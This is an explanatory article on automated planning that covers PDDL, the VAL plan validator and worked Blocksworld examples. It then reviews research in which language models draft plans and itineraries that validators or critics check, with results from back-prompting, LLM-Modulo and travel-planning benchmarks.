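# Language models that draft plans, validators that check them and people who approve them

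## What a plan is, and what it means to check one

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planning program takes a description of the current situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Researchers have built such programs since around 1970. In the last few years, people have also begun to ask for plans from language models such as GPT-4, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and can produce an itinerary or a list of robot commands within seconds. The result usually reads well, but a language model produces likely text, with no guarantee that the plan will work.

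A common remedy is to divide the work. The model drafts the plan, a separate program called a validator checks the draft, and a person supplies the goal and the rules or approves the result. How far anyone can rely on this arrangement depends on what the check does. A very small problem, worked through in full, helps to show this.

### Four blocks on a table

Planning researchers have long used a toy domain called Blocksworld, in which a single hand rearranges coloured blocks. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 an instance in which the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the blue and orange blocks are on the table. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one.

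A program cannot look at the table, so somebody has to write the situation down as a list of facts, called the *state*. The starting state here has seven facts: red is on blue, yellow is on orange, blue is on the table, orange is on the table, red is clear (nothing lies on top of it), yellow is clear, and the hand is empty. By convention, any fact missing from the list is false, so leaving out "orange is clear" is enough to record that orange is covered.

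An *action* changes the state. Blocksworld has four: pick up a block from the table, put a held block down on the table, unstack a block from the one beneath it, and stack a held block on another. Each has *preconditions*, which must be true before the hand can take the action, and *effects*, the facts the action makes true or false. To pick up a block, the block must be clear and on the table, and the hand must be empty. Afterwards the hand holds the block and those three facts are false. The *goal* is also a list of facts, usually a partial one. In this problem it contains only "orange is on red" and doesn't specify where yellow ends up.

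The actions, with their preconditions and effects, make up the *domain model*. Researchers write domain models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998 and became the field's common notation. Picking up a block looks roughly like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?b) (ontable ?b))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?b)) (not (ontable ?b))))
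```

The symbol `?b` stands for any block. One file holds the domain model, and a second describes the particular problem: which blocks exist, how they are arranged at the start and what the goal is. A *plan* is a sequence of actions in which specific blocks replace symbols such as `?b`.

### How VAL accepts one plan and rejects another

Most planning competitions have used a validator called VAL. Its developers first built it to check the several thousand plans submitted to the third International Planning Competition (Howey, Long and Fox, *VAL*, 2004). VAL takes the domain file, the problem file and a finished plan, then simulates the plan, keeping the current state as a list of facts. At each step it compares the action's preconditions with the list. If they all hold, it removes the facts that the action makes false and adds the ones it makes true. After the last step, it checks whether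 the facts on the list satisfy the goal.

Take the plan *unstack yellow from orange, put yellow down, pick up orange, stack orange on red*.

| Step | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack yellow from orange | yellow is on orange; yellow is clear; hand is empty | hand holds yellow; orange is clear | yellow is on orange; yellow is clear; hand is empty |
| 2. Put yellow down | hand holds yellow | yellow is on the table; yellow is clear; hand is empty | hand holds yellow |
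| 3. Pick up orange | orange is clear; orange is on the table; hand is empty | hand holds orange | orange is clear; orange is on the table; hand is empty |
| 4. Stack orange on red | hand holds orange; red is clear | orange is on red; orange is clear; hand is empty | hand holds orange; red is clear |

Step 3 picks up orange, which requires the fact "orange is clear". That fact is missing at the start, and step 1 adds it. Step 2 puts yellow down so that the hand is free to pick up orange. Red is clear from the start until step 4 puts orange on it. The final list describes a tower of orange on red on blue, with yellow beside it on the table. It includes "orange is on red", and VAL accepts the plan.

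Without its first two steps, the plan begins with *pick up orange*. Orange is on the table and the hand is empty, but orange is not clear because yellow is still on top of it. VAL rejects the plan at step 1 and reports the unmet precondition.

Checking only whether the goal was reached would have missed the mistake. If we apply the effects of the two remaining steps anyway, "orange is on red" appears on the list, but so does the old entry "yellow is on orange". The hand has in effect lifted two blocks at once, which the rules forbid. A plan can also obey the rules without reaching the goal, as it would if it stopped after step 3 and left orange in mid-air. Howey and colleagues therefore call a plan *executable* if each step's preconditions hold when that step is due, and *valid* only if it is executable and also ends in a state that satisfies the goal.

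In symbols, a state *s* is a set of facts, and an action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), adds the facts add(*a*) and deletes the facts del(*a*). Taking *a* in *s* produces the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ from the starting state *s*₀ is valid if pre(*a*ᵢ) ⊆ *s*ᵢ₋₁ at every step and the goal is a subset of *s*ₙ, where *s*ᵢ is the state after action *a*ᵢ.

VAL can also print advice on a failed plan. For the plan that begins with *pick up orange*, the advice amounts to "make orange clear", but it doesn't include the step of unstacking yellow. Finding the actions for a repair is the job of a *planner*, a program that searches for a plan, and Howey and colleagues note that this is, in the worst case, as hard as planning itself. Valmeekam and colleagues tried pairing a language model with each kind of program. A planner called LPG searches for a correct plan, starting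 from the model's flawed draft. VAL points out the error so that the model can try again.

### Sound, complete, optimal

A validator is *sound* if it never accepts an invalid plan, and *complete* if it never rejects a valid one. Soundness usually matters more, because carrying out an invalid plan tends to do more harm than redrafting a valid one.

Real validators fall short on both counts. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found faulty plans that VAL accepted and correct ones that made it crash. They wrote their own validator and proved, using proof-checking software, that it implements their written definition of a valid plan. That definition takes 50 lines, against 224 in VAL, though the comparison is rough because the two programs support different features. Brevity matters because people trust a validator for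 being simple enough to inspect, which a planner usually is not, as Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) explain in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*. They add that a complicated or ambiguous planning language removes that advantage. VAL's download page, King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, lists bug fixes up to 2011 and disclaims any warranty of reliability.

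VAL is still a useful tool, and its bugs are a smaller worry than errors in the domain model. Even a proof that a validator is sound shows only that the plans it accepts are valid under a given definition and domain model, not that the model matches the world. If "the block must be clear" were deleted from the Blocksworld file, a sound validator would accept *pick up orange* as a first step. Such mistakes are easy to make. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013), which uses PDDL models of response teams, warns that a model may give the wrong number of responders or omit constraints that people take for granted.

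A valid plan is not necessarily *optimal*, either. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest possible cost. If every action has the same cost, the four-step plan is optimal, because yellow and orange both have to move and moving a block takes two actions. But VAL would also accept a six-step plan that first moves red onto the table. *ProtoReasoning* (2025), a study that trains language models on planning problems, counts any plan that VAL passes as correct when the task is only to reach the goal. When the task is to find a lowest-cost plan, the study uses a planner, Fast Downward, to find the lowest cost.

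### Why checking is cheap and finding is not

The validator VAL checks a Blocksworld plan in one pass, with a handful of comparisons per step. A planner has to choose among sequences of actions, and the number of situations those sequences can lead to grows very fast with the number of blocks. Four blocks can be arranged on a table in 73 ways, and ten blocks in 58,941,091.

Blocksworld has a shortcut, though. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, points out that one can always take every tower apart and then build the goal from the table up. With ten blocks this takes at most 36 steps (nine blocks down, nine blocks up, two actions each). Anyone who knows this can easily find *some* plan, although finding the shortest one is hard. But the shortcut is specific to Blocksworld, and a program that must plan in whatever domain it receives has no equivalent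 to rely on.

Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is, in general, *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. The complete problems are the hardest in that class. Computer scientists do not expect a fast general method for them, though nobody has proved that there is none. Bylander's result holds even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects.

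Planning is difficult partly because actions can undo the effects of earlier ones. If actions could only make facts true, no plan would need more steps than there are facts, and the problem would drop to the class called NP-complete, where solutions are short and quick to check but may be hard to find. When actions can also make facts false, the shortest plan may be exponentially long.

Checking each step of a plan takes little computation, but a plan with a trillion steps would still take a long time to check. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, observe that plans are short in most practical cases, and that a plan then serves as its own certificate because anyone who doubts it can execute the steps. A claim that no plan exists, or that a plan is optimal, needs a separate certificate, which can be exponentially long.

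The advantage also depends on using the basic formalism. PDDL+, a richer version of the language, can describe processes that run by themselves, such as a bath filling, and events that they trigger. Fox and Long prove that no algorithm can decide the validity of every PDDL+ plan (*Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*, 2006, under *Expressive Power of PDDL+*). They show how to write any computer program as PDDL+ events so that a plan is valid only if the program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

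Checking a plan is usually easier than finding one, which is why the labour is divided between a language model and a validator. The model can guess at a plan if a quick check of the steps exposes a bad guess. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) explain that the soundness of the combined system comes from the validators, whatever the quality of the drafts. Its completeness depends on the model, because the system can't return a valid plan if the model never proposes one.

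### Draft, check, approve

The arrangement is older than language models. In their work on operations for the Mars lander Beagle 2, Howey and colleagues described a cycle in which human planners drafted a plan, VAL listed its faults, and the planners revised and resubmitted it. They kept people involved because no planning language could express goals that are political, ambiguous or likely to change, and this is still true.

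When a language model is part of the planning cycle, it *drafts* the plan instead of the person. A program still *checks* the plan, at least where somebody has written rules precise enough for it to apply. The person *approves* the plan, deciding whether it should go ahead given whatever the rules leave out. In practice these jobs overlap, and "a human checked it" or "the system verified it" can mean very different things.

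VAL compares a plan with two files, not with the blocks themselves. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) calls such files the "ground truth", which is reasonable for a puzzle because the files define its world. When the plan is for a building site or a rover, the files are only someone's description of the world.

Researchers wrote the standard for Blocksworld, and generations of other researchers have used it since. A standard that someone drew up last week for a single job deserves less confidence, and one that a language model wrote may contain the same misunderstanding as the draft it is supposed to test.

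Checking a four-step plan with VAL takes almost no work, but only because the domain model already exists. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a verifier can take substantial work to build, and that using a simulator instead does not avoid this work, because someone has to write the simulator. If nobody builds either one, a person has to read each plan in full, including every new draft.

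## A language model and the VAL validator in Blocksworld

Much of the later work on pairing a language model with a validator goes back to a 2023 experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues. They first asked GPT-4 to solve planning problems by itself, then had it try again using VAL's reports of its mistakes. Newer models solve far more of these problems unaided, so the percentages are out of date, but the findings about retries and feedback have held up better.

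### GPT-4 on its own

The researchers generated 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Each prompt explained the four actions and their restrictions in English, showed one solved example and set a new problem. GPT-4 answered with a list of commands such as "put down the yellow block". A program translated these into PDDL, and VAL checked the plan against the domain file. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, so the same prompt should produce the same plan each time.

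GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 206 of the 600 problems, or 34%. It also solved the four-block puzzle from the worked example, but took six steps instead of four because it moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. Leaving out the solved example made almost no difference (210 problems), and neither did asking GPT-4 to write out the state before and after every action (214). GPT-4 did worse with PDDL prompts, solving 75 problems with an example and 106 without one. In Logistics, a domain in which trucks and aeroplanes carry packages within and between cities, it solved 28 of 200 problems, or 14%.

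Besides breaking rules, GPT-4 left needed actions out of some Blocksworld plans. The researchers also checked the plans with all preconditions removed and no action able to make a fact false, and about 39% still failed. Under those conditions, a plan fails only if some fact in the goal never becomes true, so an action that would have made it true must be missing.

### Fifteen rounds with VAL

For the second test, Valmeekam and colleagues took problems that GPT-4 had already failed, 50 from each of three domains. After each invalid plan, a program turned VAL's output into an English message and added it to the conversation. GPT-4 then wrote a new plan. The researchers allowed up to 15 rounds of this process, called back-prompting, for each problem.

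The message begins "The above plan is invalid". It then gives the first action the hand cannot carry out, its step number and the unmet precondition, for instance "the red block is clear". If every action can be carried out, the message lists the goal conditions the plan leaves unmet. The message doesn't suggest a repair.

| Domain | Valid at the first attempt | Solved with feedback, out of 50 earlier failures | Average rounds when solved |
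|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 206 of 600 (34%) | 41 (82%) | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 28 of 200 (14%) | 35 (70%) | 3.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld (renamed) | 26 of 600 (4%) | 5 (10%) | 7.0 |

In one published conversation, VAL's feedback helped GPT-4 correct one error but not another. The blocks start as a single tower, with yellow on red, red on orange and orange on blue. The goal is red on yellow and yellow on blue. GPT-4 began by unstacking red, although yellow was on top of it. VAL reported this, and GPT-4 corrected the opening. The next two drafts failed at step 7 and the three after that at step 9, each time because GPT-4 had put another block on yellow before trying to move yellow. It needed to put yellow on blue first, but VAL's message gave only the violated precondition, that yellow must be clear, and GPT-4 did not work out the order from that. Its seventh draft broke no rules but built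 the wrong tower, the same one as in the prompt's solved example.

GPT-4 had initially failed all 50 Blocksworld problems in the sample, so the 82% success rate is a rise from zero, not from its 34% on all the Blocksworld problems. This is easy to misread in the 2024 position paper by Kambhampati and colleagues, who cite the same experiment and write that performance in Blocksworld "improves to 82%" and in Logistics to 70%. If the 50 problems are typical of GPT-4's failures, the loop would solve about 88% of all the Blocksworld problems (the 34% that were right at once, plus 82% of the other 66%). The same calculation gives about 74% for Logistics and 14% for Mystery Blocksworld. These figures are rough because the samples are small. In Blocksworld, 41 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate between about 69% and 90%.

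Back-prompting improved the results but cost more per problem. Valmeekam and colleagues spent $149 on back-prompting for 150 problems, or about a dollar each. Their roughly 8,000 single attempts with GPT-4 cost $231, or about three cents each.

### What fifteen retries ought to achieve

The experiment had no comparison group in which GPT-4 tried again without VAL's feedback. Some arithmetic can help estimate what retries alone might have achieved.

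The loop failed on nine of 50 problems, but it would be expected to fail on none if every draft had a 34% chance of being valid, regardless of what came before. Fifteen drafts in a row would then all fail with probability 0.66¹⁵, or about 0.2%, so the loop would solve 99.8% of problems. This would be true even of problems that GPT-4 had already failed, because a past failure would not affect the next draft's chance of being valid.

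A lower chance of success per draft doesn't fit the results either. With an 11% chance in each round, the loop would reach 82% after fifteen rounds, but the solved problems would have taken six rounds on average instead of the actual 3.7. For Logistics, the same calculation gives 6.5 rounds, compared with 3.3 in the experiment. GPT-4 seems to have repaired some drafts quickly and others hardly ever.

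There are two likely reasons. One is that some problems are harder for the model than others, though the researchers found that GPT-4's success at the first attempt did not vary with the length of the shortest plan. The other is that all the drafts for a problem belong to one conversation, in which GPT-4 can repeat itself, as it did with the yellow block.

A model seems to keep failing on the same problems even when its attempts don't share a conversation. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), from the same research group, tests a model that answers the original prompt repeatedly without feedback. A single attempt solved 40% of the Blocksworld problems, and repeated sampling reached 68% in one condition and 72% in another. Just three independent attempts at the single-attempt rate would have solved 78%. Multiplying out the failure rate of a single draft therefore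 overestimates how many problems a loop like this will solve.

### The same puzzles under other names

Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with different names. The blocks become "object a", "object b" and so on, and the actions and facts get names that have nothing to do with stacking.

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up | attack |
| put down | succumb |
| unstack from | feast from |
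| stack on | overcome from |
| is clear | province |
| is on the table | planet |
| hand is empty | harmony |
| hand holds | pain |
| is on | craves |

To a planner, Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem as Blocksworld. A planner compares symbols with symbols, and replacing every "clear" with "province" throughout both files doesn't change the results of those comparisons. Valmeekam and colleagues found that the planner LPG, starting from an empty plan, needed an average of 15.8 search steps in each domain. Drew McDermott introduced such disguised domains into the planning competition in 1998 to make sure that the competing planners did not depend on any particular domain.

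GPT-4's success rate, however, fell from 34% to 4%. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, attributes this to what he calls approximate retrieval. In his view, a language model reconstructs something plausible from the text it learned from instead of searching for a plan, and that text contains plenty about stacking blocks but nothing about objects that crave each other. The main problem was probably the loss of helpful ordinary words rather than misleading associations from the new ones, since GPT-4 did no better when the researchers used random strings as names (12 of 600).

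The drop is strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar names, but it doesn't settle whether the model could reason at all. The researchers tested people only on the ordinary version, so the study doesn't show how much the renaming would have hampered them. The English prompt in the appendix also mistakenly lists "pain" among both the facts that stacking makes true and the facts it makes false. That mistake can't account for much of the drop, though, because GPT-4 solved only 17 of 600 renamed problems when given them in PDDL.

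One of the published failures is the four-block puzzle from the worked example with its blocks and actions renamed. Red is object a, blue is b, orange is c and yellow is d. GPT-4 had solved the plain English version on its first attempt. In the renamed version, its sixth draft had eight steps, and the last four were *feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, overcome c from a*. These match the four-step plan that VAL accepts (unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange, stack it on red), but the first four steps had put blue on top of red. VAL reported that "province object a" did not hold at step 8, which means that red was not clear. Deleting the first four steps would have solved the problem, but GPT-4 answered that the goal was impossible and repeated this until the rounds ran out.

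With feedback, GPT-4 solved five of the 50 renamed problems, and the loop ended without a plan for the other 45. The five plans are as trustworthy as the 41 from ordinary Blocksworld, because VAL checked them with the same simulation, which the names don't affect.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues turned the experiment into a general design called LLM-Modulo. It runs as follows:

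1. The user states the problem, and the language model may help to fill in missing details.
2. The model drafts a plan.
3. A translation step puts the draft into the format that each checker needs.
4. The checkers, or *critics*, test it. Hard critics test correctness and soft critics judge matters such as style.
5. If a hard critic rejects the draft, a controller collects the objections into a new prompt, and the model drafts again.

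The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the rounds run out. VAL can serve as the hard critic for PDDL problems, but a simulator or a set of software tests can also be used. Designs with several critics are especially useful in tasks like travel planning.

An expert helps to write the domain model once per domain, and a user clarifies each new problem. The design keeps people out of the repeated drafting, partly to save their time. Kambhampati also wants to avoid the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioners. A person who knows the answer and keeps asking "are you sure about step 3?" may be steering the model towards it, in which case the person deserves credit for the solution. VAL cannot steer the model this way because it does not know the solution, but it does add information about the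 problem by identifying the step that fails.

The system outputs a plan only if the hard critics have accepted it, so its soundness depends on them and would hold even if the drafts were random. This assumes that the critics test the same plan that someone will carry out. In the Blocksworld experiment, a fixed template translated each draft into a form the validator could check. LLM-Modulo allows a language model to do the translation, so a mistranslated draft could pass even though the original contains an error.

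The loop is not guaranteed to find a plan, whereas a planner that searches systematically will eventually find a solution if one exists, given enough time and memory. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the controller could vary its prompts to produce different kinds of drafts, which improves the odds of finding a plan but does not guarantee it. The loop also cannot distinguish a problem that has no solution from one that the model has failed to solve. When GPT-4 answered that the disguised puzzle was impossible, VAL could only report that the goal was still unmet.

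### Why not simply use a planner?

Anyone who can run VAL on a problem already has a domain file and a problem file, which are the only inputs a planner needs. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that where a planner can solve the problem, it may need orders of magnitude less computing than a language model paired with VAL.

The researchers defend the loop for problems other than Blocksworld. A planner accepts only what its input language can express, whereas each critic in the loop has to handle only its own aspect of the plan. The researchers also consider critics easier to combine than planners. They compare the loop to mission planning at NASA, where various people and programs each examine a plan from their own perspective and at most report no objection.

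Using several critics is reasonable, but it gives up part of the guarantee, because a plan that passes them is safe only from the faults they test for. In Blocksworld, VAL tests for every fault, because the domain file defines the whole world. The guarantee is therefore strongest on problems that a planner could solve without a language model. A loop between a language model and a validator might also help with problems that PDDL can express but that are too large for a planner to search, but puzzles with three to five blocks don't test this.

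### Letting a planner repair the draft

The planner LPG starts from a *seed plan*, looks for flaws such as unmet preconditions, and changes the plan step by step until none remain. Valmeekam and colleagues gave LPG GPT-4's drafts as seeds. For comparison, they started it from an empty plan and from a random plan as long as the draft.

| Average search steps from | Empty plan | Random plan | GPT-4's draft |
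|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Logistics | 77.5 | 144.4 | 51.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.5 | 16.1 |

All the repaired plans were valid, as expected from a sound planner. The Logistics figures leave out 21 of the 200 problems because LPG did not find a plan for them within its limit of 550 steps. Compared with having no draft, GPT-4's drafts reduced the planner's work in Blocksworld and Logistics but slightly increased it in Mystery Blocksworld.

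The drafts saved less work than the step counts suggest, because the counts leave out the time GPT-4 took to write them. The repaired plans were also longer, averaging 10.8 actions in Blocksworld against 8.5 when LPG started from nothing. The quality of the draft matters too. An earlier version of the study used drafts by an older model, Instruct-GPT3. LPG repaired all 600 within seven seconds, including the call to the model, but Valmeekam and colleagues estimated that more than half of the final plan might be LPG's work.

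*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) uses a similar method mainly to measure the drafts. It keeps the usable part of the model's plan and has the planner Fast Downward complete it. The length of the added part roughly indicates how far the draft was from a solution.

If a planner is available, having it repair the language model's draft is safer in Blocksworld than back-prompting the model. LPG turned every draft into a valid plan, while 15 rounds of back-prompting left 9 of 50 problems unsolved.

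### How much the feedback should say

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* compares a bare "wrong" from VAL with more informative messages. In Blocksworld, the bare verdict led to valid plans for 60% of the problems. Reporting the first error raised this to 87%, and reporting all the errors gave 83%. The bare verdict did no better than repeated sampling without any feedback (68% and 72%), so most of the benefit came from telling the model where its plan failed. In Mystery Blocksworld, the model could not act on more precise feedback, and the rates were 10% with the bare verdict, 8% with the first error and 6% with all the errors.

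In the more recent *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) collect corrections in advance instead of sending them to the model during the task. The model attempts a set of training problems, writing out its reasoning in a fixed format. A program finds the first step that breaks a rule and works out which actions were allowed at that point. It then adds this correction to the prompt as a small example for all later problems. At test time the model gets a single attempt and no validator.

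DeepSeek V3 solved 10% of five-block Blocksworld problems when it had only the instructions. The fixed format alone raised this to 48%, and adding corrections from 60 training problems raised it to 66%. The format therefore contributed more than the corrections, but the corrections took the model past the 51% it reached with feedback from a simulator during the task.

Kumar and Cohen also varied the choice of error, using mazes and the model Claude Haiku 4.5. These are the percentages of 100 new mazes that the model solved, with and without a drawn map in the prompt:

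| Corrections in the prompt | With map | Without map |
|---|---|---|
| First error in each attempt | 57 | 30 |
| All errors | 56 | 28 |
| Last error | 46 | 18 |
| A correct example from a random position | 51 | 8 |

With only 100 mazes, the gaps of a few points in the first column could be due to chance. But without the map, corrections aimed at real errors clearly worked better than random examples. Kumar and Cohen focus on the first error because an impossible action leaves the state undefined, so any later errors may come from the same mistake. VAL's message in the 2023 experiment also stopped at the first failing step.

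The corrections also have to be right. When Kumar and Cohen corrupted half of them, the share of mazes solved with the map fell from 55% to 35%.

Pointing out illegal steps helps a model obey the rules but doesn't show it how to reach the goal. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, the corrected prompt led to executable plans in 46% of cases, but only 20% reached the goal. A legal push can still leave a box stuck in a corner. Similarly, GPT-4's seventh draft in the tower puzzle broke no rules but built the wrong tower.

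A validator can offer a little more help without planning. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) tests this in TextWorld, an environment for text-based games. The plain message indicates only that a certain command is not allowed. The fuller message also includes the command that the validator found and a list of the commands allowed at that point, and it led to much better repairs for the same amount of computing. A program can produce this list with little computation by testing each command's preconditions in the current state, but it would have to plan to work out which allowed command leads to the goal.

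## Travel itineraries and meeting schedules checked by several critics

Travel planning has no equivalent of the Blocksworld domain file, which defines everything that can go wrong with a plan. A traveller may want to stay within a budget, sleep in the right city and eat Mexican food at least once, and these wishes have little to do with one another. A separate small program can still check each one.

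Planning a trip is also a different kind of problem from stacking blocks. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) class it as scheduling in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, which mostly involves allocating resources. The model must fill a fixed set of slots (flights, hotels, three meals a day) with choices that are all compatible. Computer scientists call this *constraint satisfaction*. It is NP-hard in general, but easier than the PSPACE-complete planning problems that Bylander studied.

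### TravelPlanner and Natural Plan

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on 1,225 requests for trips within the United States lasting three, five or seven days. Each request gives a departure city, a destination, dates and a budget, and the harder ones add conditions on the room, the food or the means of transport. The itinerary must use a fixed database of nearly four million records, most of them flights. In the full version of the test, the model searches the database with tools. In a simpler version, it receives the relevant records with the request. GPT-4-Turbo met every rule for 0.6% of the requests in the full version and 4.4% in the simpler one.

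Twenty graduate students wrote the reference itineraries, one per request, in about 12 minutes each. Later papers credit people with a success rate of 100%, but that is because the researchers accepted an itinerary only if it passed every test, to make sure that each request had a solution. They also reset the budgets to match what the students' itineraries cost, because a generous budget would have made the task too easy.

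Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *NATURAL PLAN*, set three smaller tasks and supply all the necessary information in the prompt:

- *Trip Planning* (1,600 problems): put three to ten European cities in order, using only direct flights, with a fixed length of stay in each city and appointments on certain days.
- *Meeting Planning* (1,000 problems): meet as many friends as possible in San Francisco in one day.
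- *Calendar Scheduling* (1,000 problems): find a time when everyone is free for a meeting.

Zheng and colleagues designed each problem to have only one solution, so they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the stored one. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) found calendar problems with several valid answers, which meant the original scoring could reject a valid meeting time. They changed the scoring to accept every valid answer.

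### From rules to critics

Gundawar and colleagues ran the LLM-Modulo loop on TravelPlanner and the three Natural Plan tasks, using the benchmarks' own scoring code as critics. TravelPlanner has 13 rules. Xie and colleagues consider the first eight in the table common sense, and the other five come from the traveller's request. The percentages are for GPT-4-Turbo's single attempts at the hardest requests, in the simpler version of the test.

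| The critic checks that | Itineraries that passed |
|---|---|
| every flight, hotel and restaurant is in the database | 79.3% |
| no important item, such as a night's accommodation, is missing | 96.2% |
| each day's activities are in that day's city | 82.4% |
| the route between cities is reasonable | 99.1% |
| no restaurant appears twice | 87.8% |
| no attraction appears twice | 100% |
| the means of transport are compatible (no flights on a trip with one's own car) | 87.5% |
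| the stay meets the accommodation's minimum number of nights | 30.1% |
| the total cost is within the budget | 25.1% |
| the accommodation allows what the travellers need, such as pets | 43.6% |
| the requested cuisines appear | 46.7% |
| the room is of the requested type | 56.7% |
| the trip respects "no flights" or "no self-driving" | 77.5% |

Most of these tests are simple to program. To find a repeated restaurant, a critic looks for duplicate names across all the days. The budget critic adds up the group's transport, meals and accommodation costs and compares the total with the limit. No critic checks opening hours, and none could with this database, which lists an address, phone number and website for each attraction but not its hours. An itinerary that passes every test can therefore still include a museum visit on a day the museum is closed.

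GPT-4-Turbo passed 80.6% of the common-sense checks across the 1,000 test requests, but only 15.2% of its itineraries passed all eight. That is close to the 18% expected if each check passed independently at that rate. The model has the most trouble with the budget and the minimum stay, probably because they depend on the whole trip rather than on a single choice.

The Natural Plan tasks need fewer critics. Trip Planning has three, which check the length of each stay, the available flights and the appointments. Calendar Scheduling has one, which looks for clashes with people's existing meetings. Meeting Planning also has one, which tests whether each meeting is possible at the stated time and place. It doesn't test whether a different schedule would include more friends, so a schedule can pass without being optimal.

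### A trip to Myrtle Beach

In one example from the study, a traveller in Washington wants to spend three days in Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, for at most $1,400. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, drafts the itinerary in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that programs can read. In the group's earlier study, *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the model wrote ordinary prose, which a language model then converted to JSON. Both versions run a format critic first because the other critics can't work with missing or unreadable fields.

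The draft's first day has a morning flight, two attractions, lunch at Exotic India, dinner at Twigly and a night in the "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute". The format is fine, but the other critics find that the stay is shorter than the room's minimum and that the breakfast on day 3 is not in the database. The controller puts both faults into a numbered list and sends it to the model with the original request, the travel data and the rejected draft.

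The published example ends with the request for a corrected itinerary. In the full loop, the critics check each new version from the beginning, since fixing one fault can cause another. For instance, a room with a shorter minimum stay might cost more and exceed the budget. The researchers allowed up to ten rounds.

None of the critics flagged the room's location, although the Pratt Institute is in Brooklyn, New York. The database evidently lists the room under Myrtle Beach, and the critics can check only that listing. The solved example in the prompt has the same problem, with travellers to Charlotte staying in a "Room in Bushwick", another part of Brooklyn.

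The combined feedback can also leave out serious faults. In a Trip Planning example, the task is to visit ten cities in 25 days. GPT-4o mini's draft lasts 32 days and begins with a flight from Dubrovnik to Stuttgart, which is not on the list of direct flights. The feedback gives only one error: "Total duration of plan is 41, expected 34". The critic seems to count each of the nine travel days twice, once for the city left and once for the city reached, which turns 25 days into 34 and 32 into 41.

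The draft was close to a solution. Moving Manchester, Nice and Reykjavik between Dubrovnik and Stuttgart, and giving every city the requested number of days, produces a 25-day trip with flights that all exist and appointments that all fit. But nothing in the feedback suggested changing the order. The feedback was more useful in a Meeting Planning example, where it identified a 9:25 meeting with Ashley, who doesn't arrive until 9:30, so the model only had to add a five-minute wait.

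### Results after ten rounds

Each cell gives the share of problems solved in one attempt, then the share solved with up to ten rounds of the loop.

| Model | TravelPlanner | Trip Planning | Meeting Planning | Calendar Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8% → 15.0% | 6.2% → 12.1% | 32.8% → 51.9% | 36.9% → 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% → 23.9% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 56.1% → 83.3% |
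| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% → 25.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% | 57.1% → 69.5% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

The average gain per round ranges from 0.6 percentage points (GPT-4o mini) to 3.7 (GPT-4o), both in Trip Planning, but the rounds probably don't contribute equally. In the earlier study, for example, the loop fixed formatting errors within the first few rounds.

GPT-4o's large gain in Trip Planning is unusual. Zheng and colleagues had noticed that this model struggled with flight connections and travel dates, which the critics check directly. With ten cities, though, the loop only raised the number of problems it solved from zero to six out of 200. Moving one meeting is easier than reordering a whole trip, and the loop helped much more with the hardest calendar problems, raising GPT-4o's score from 50 to 75 out of 100.

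These comparisons favour the loop, because the model gets up to ten attempts and feedback from the scoring code on what was wrong with each one. Since the same code both accepts and scores the itineraries, the study can't detect itineraries that were wrongly accepted.

Gundawar and colleagues also tried several variations, mostly with GPT-4o mini on the calendar problems. As in Blocksworld, the model did about as well when the critic named only the first fault as when it named all of them, and less well when the critic only rejected the plan. Asking for several solutions at a time helped most, raising the score after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%. This gives the critic more drafts to choose from, so some of the gain comes from extra guesses rather than better use of feedback.

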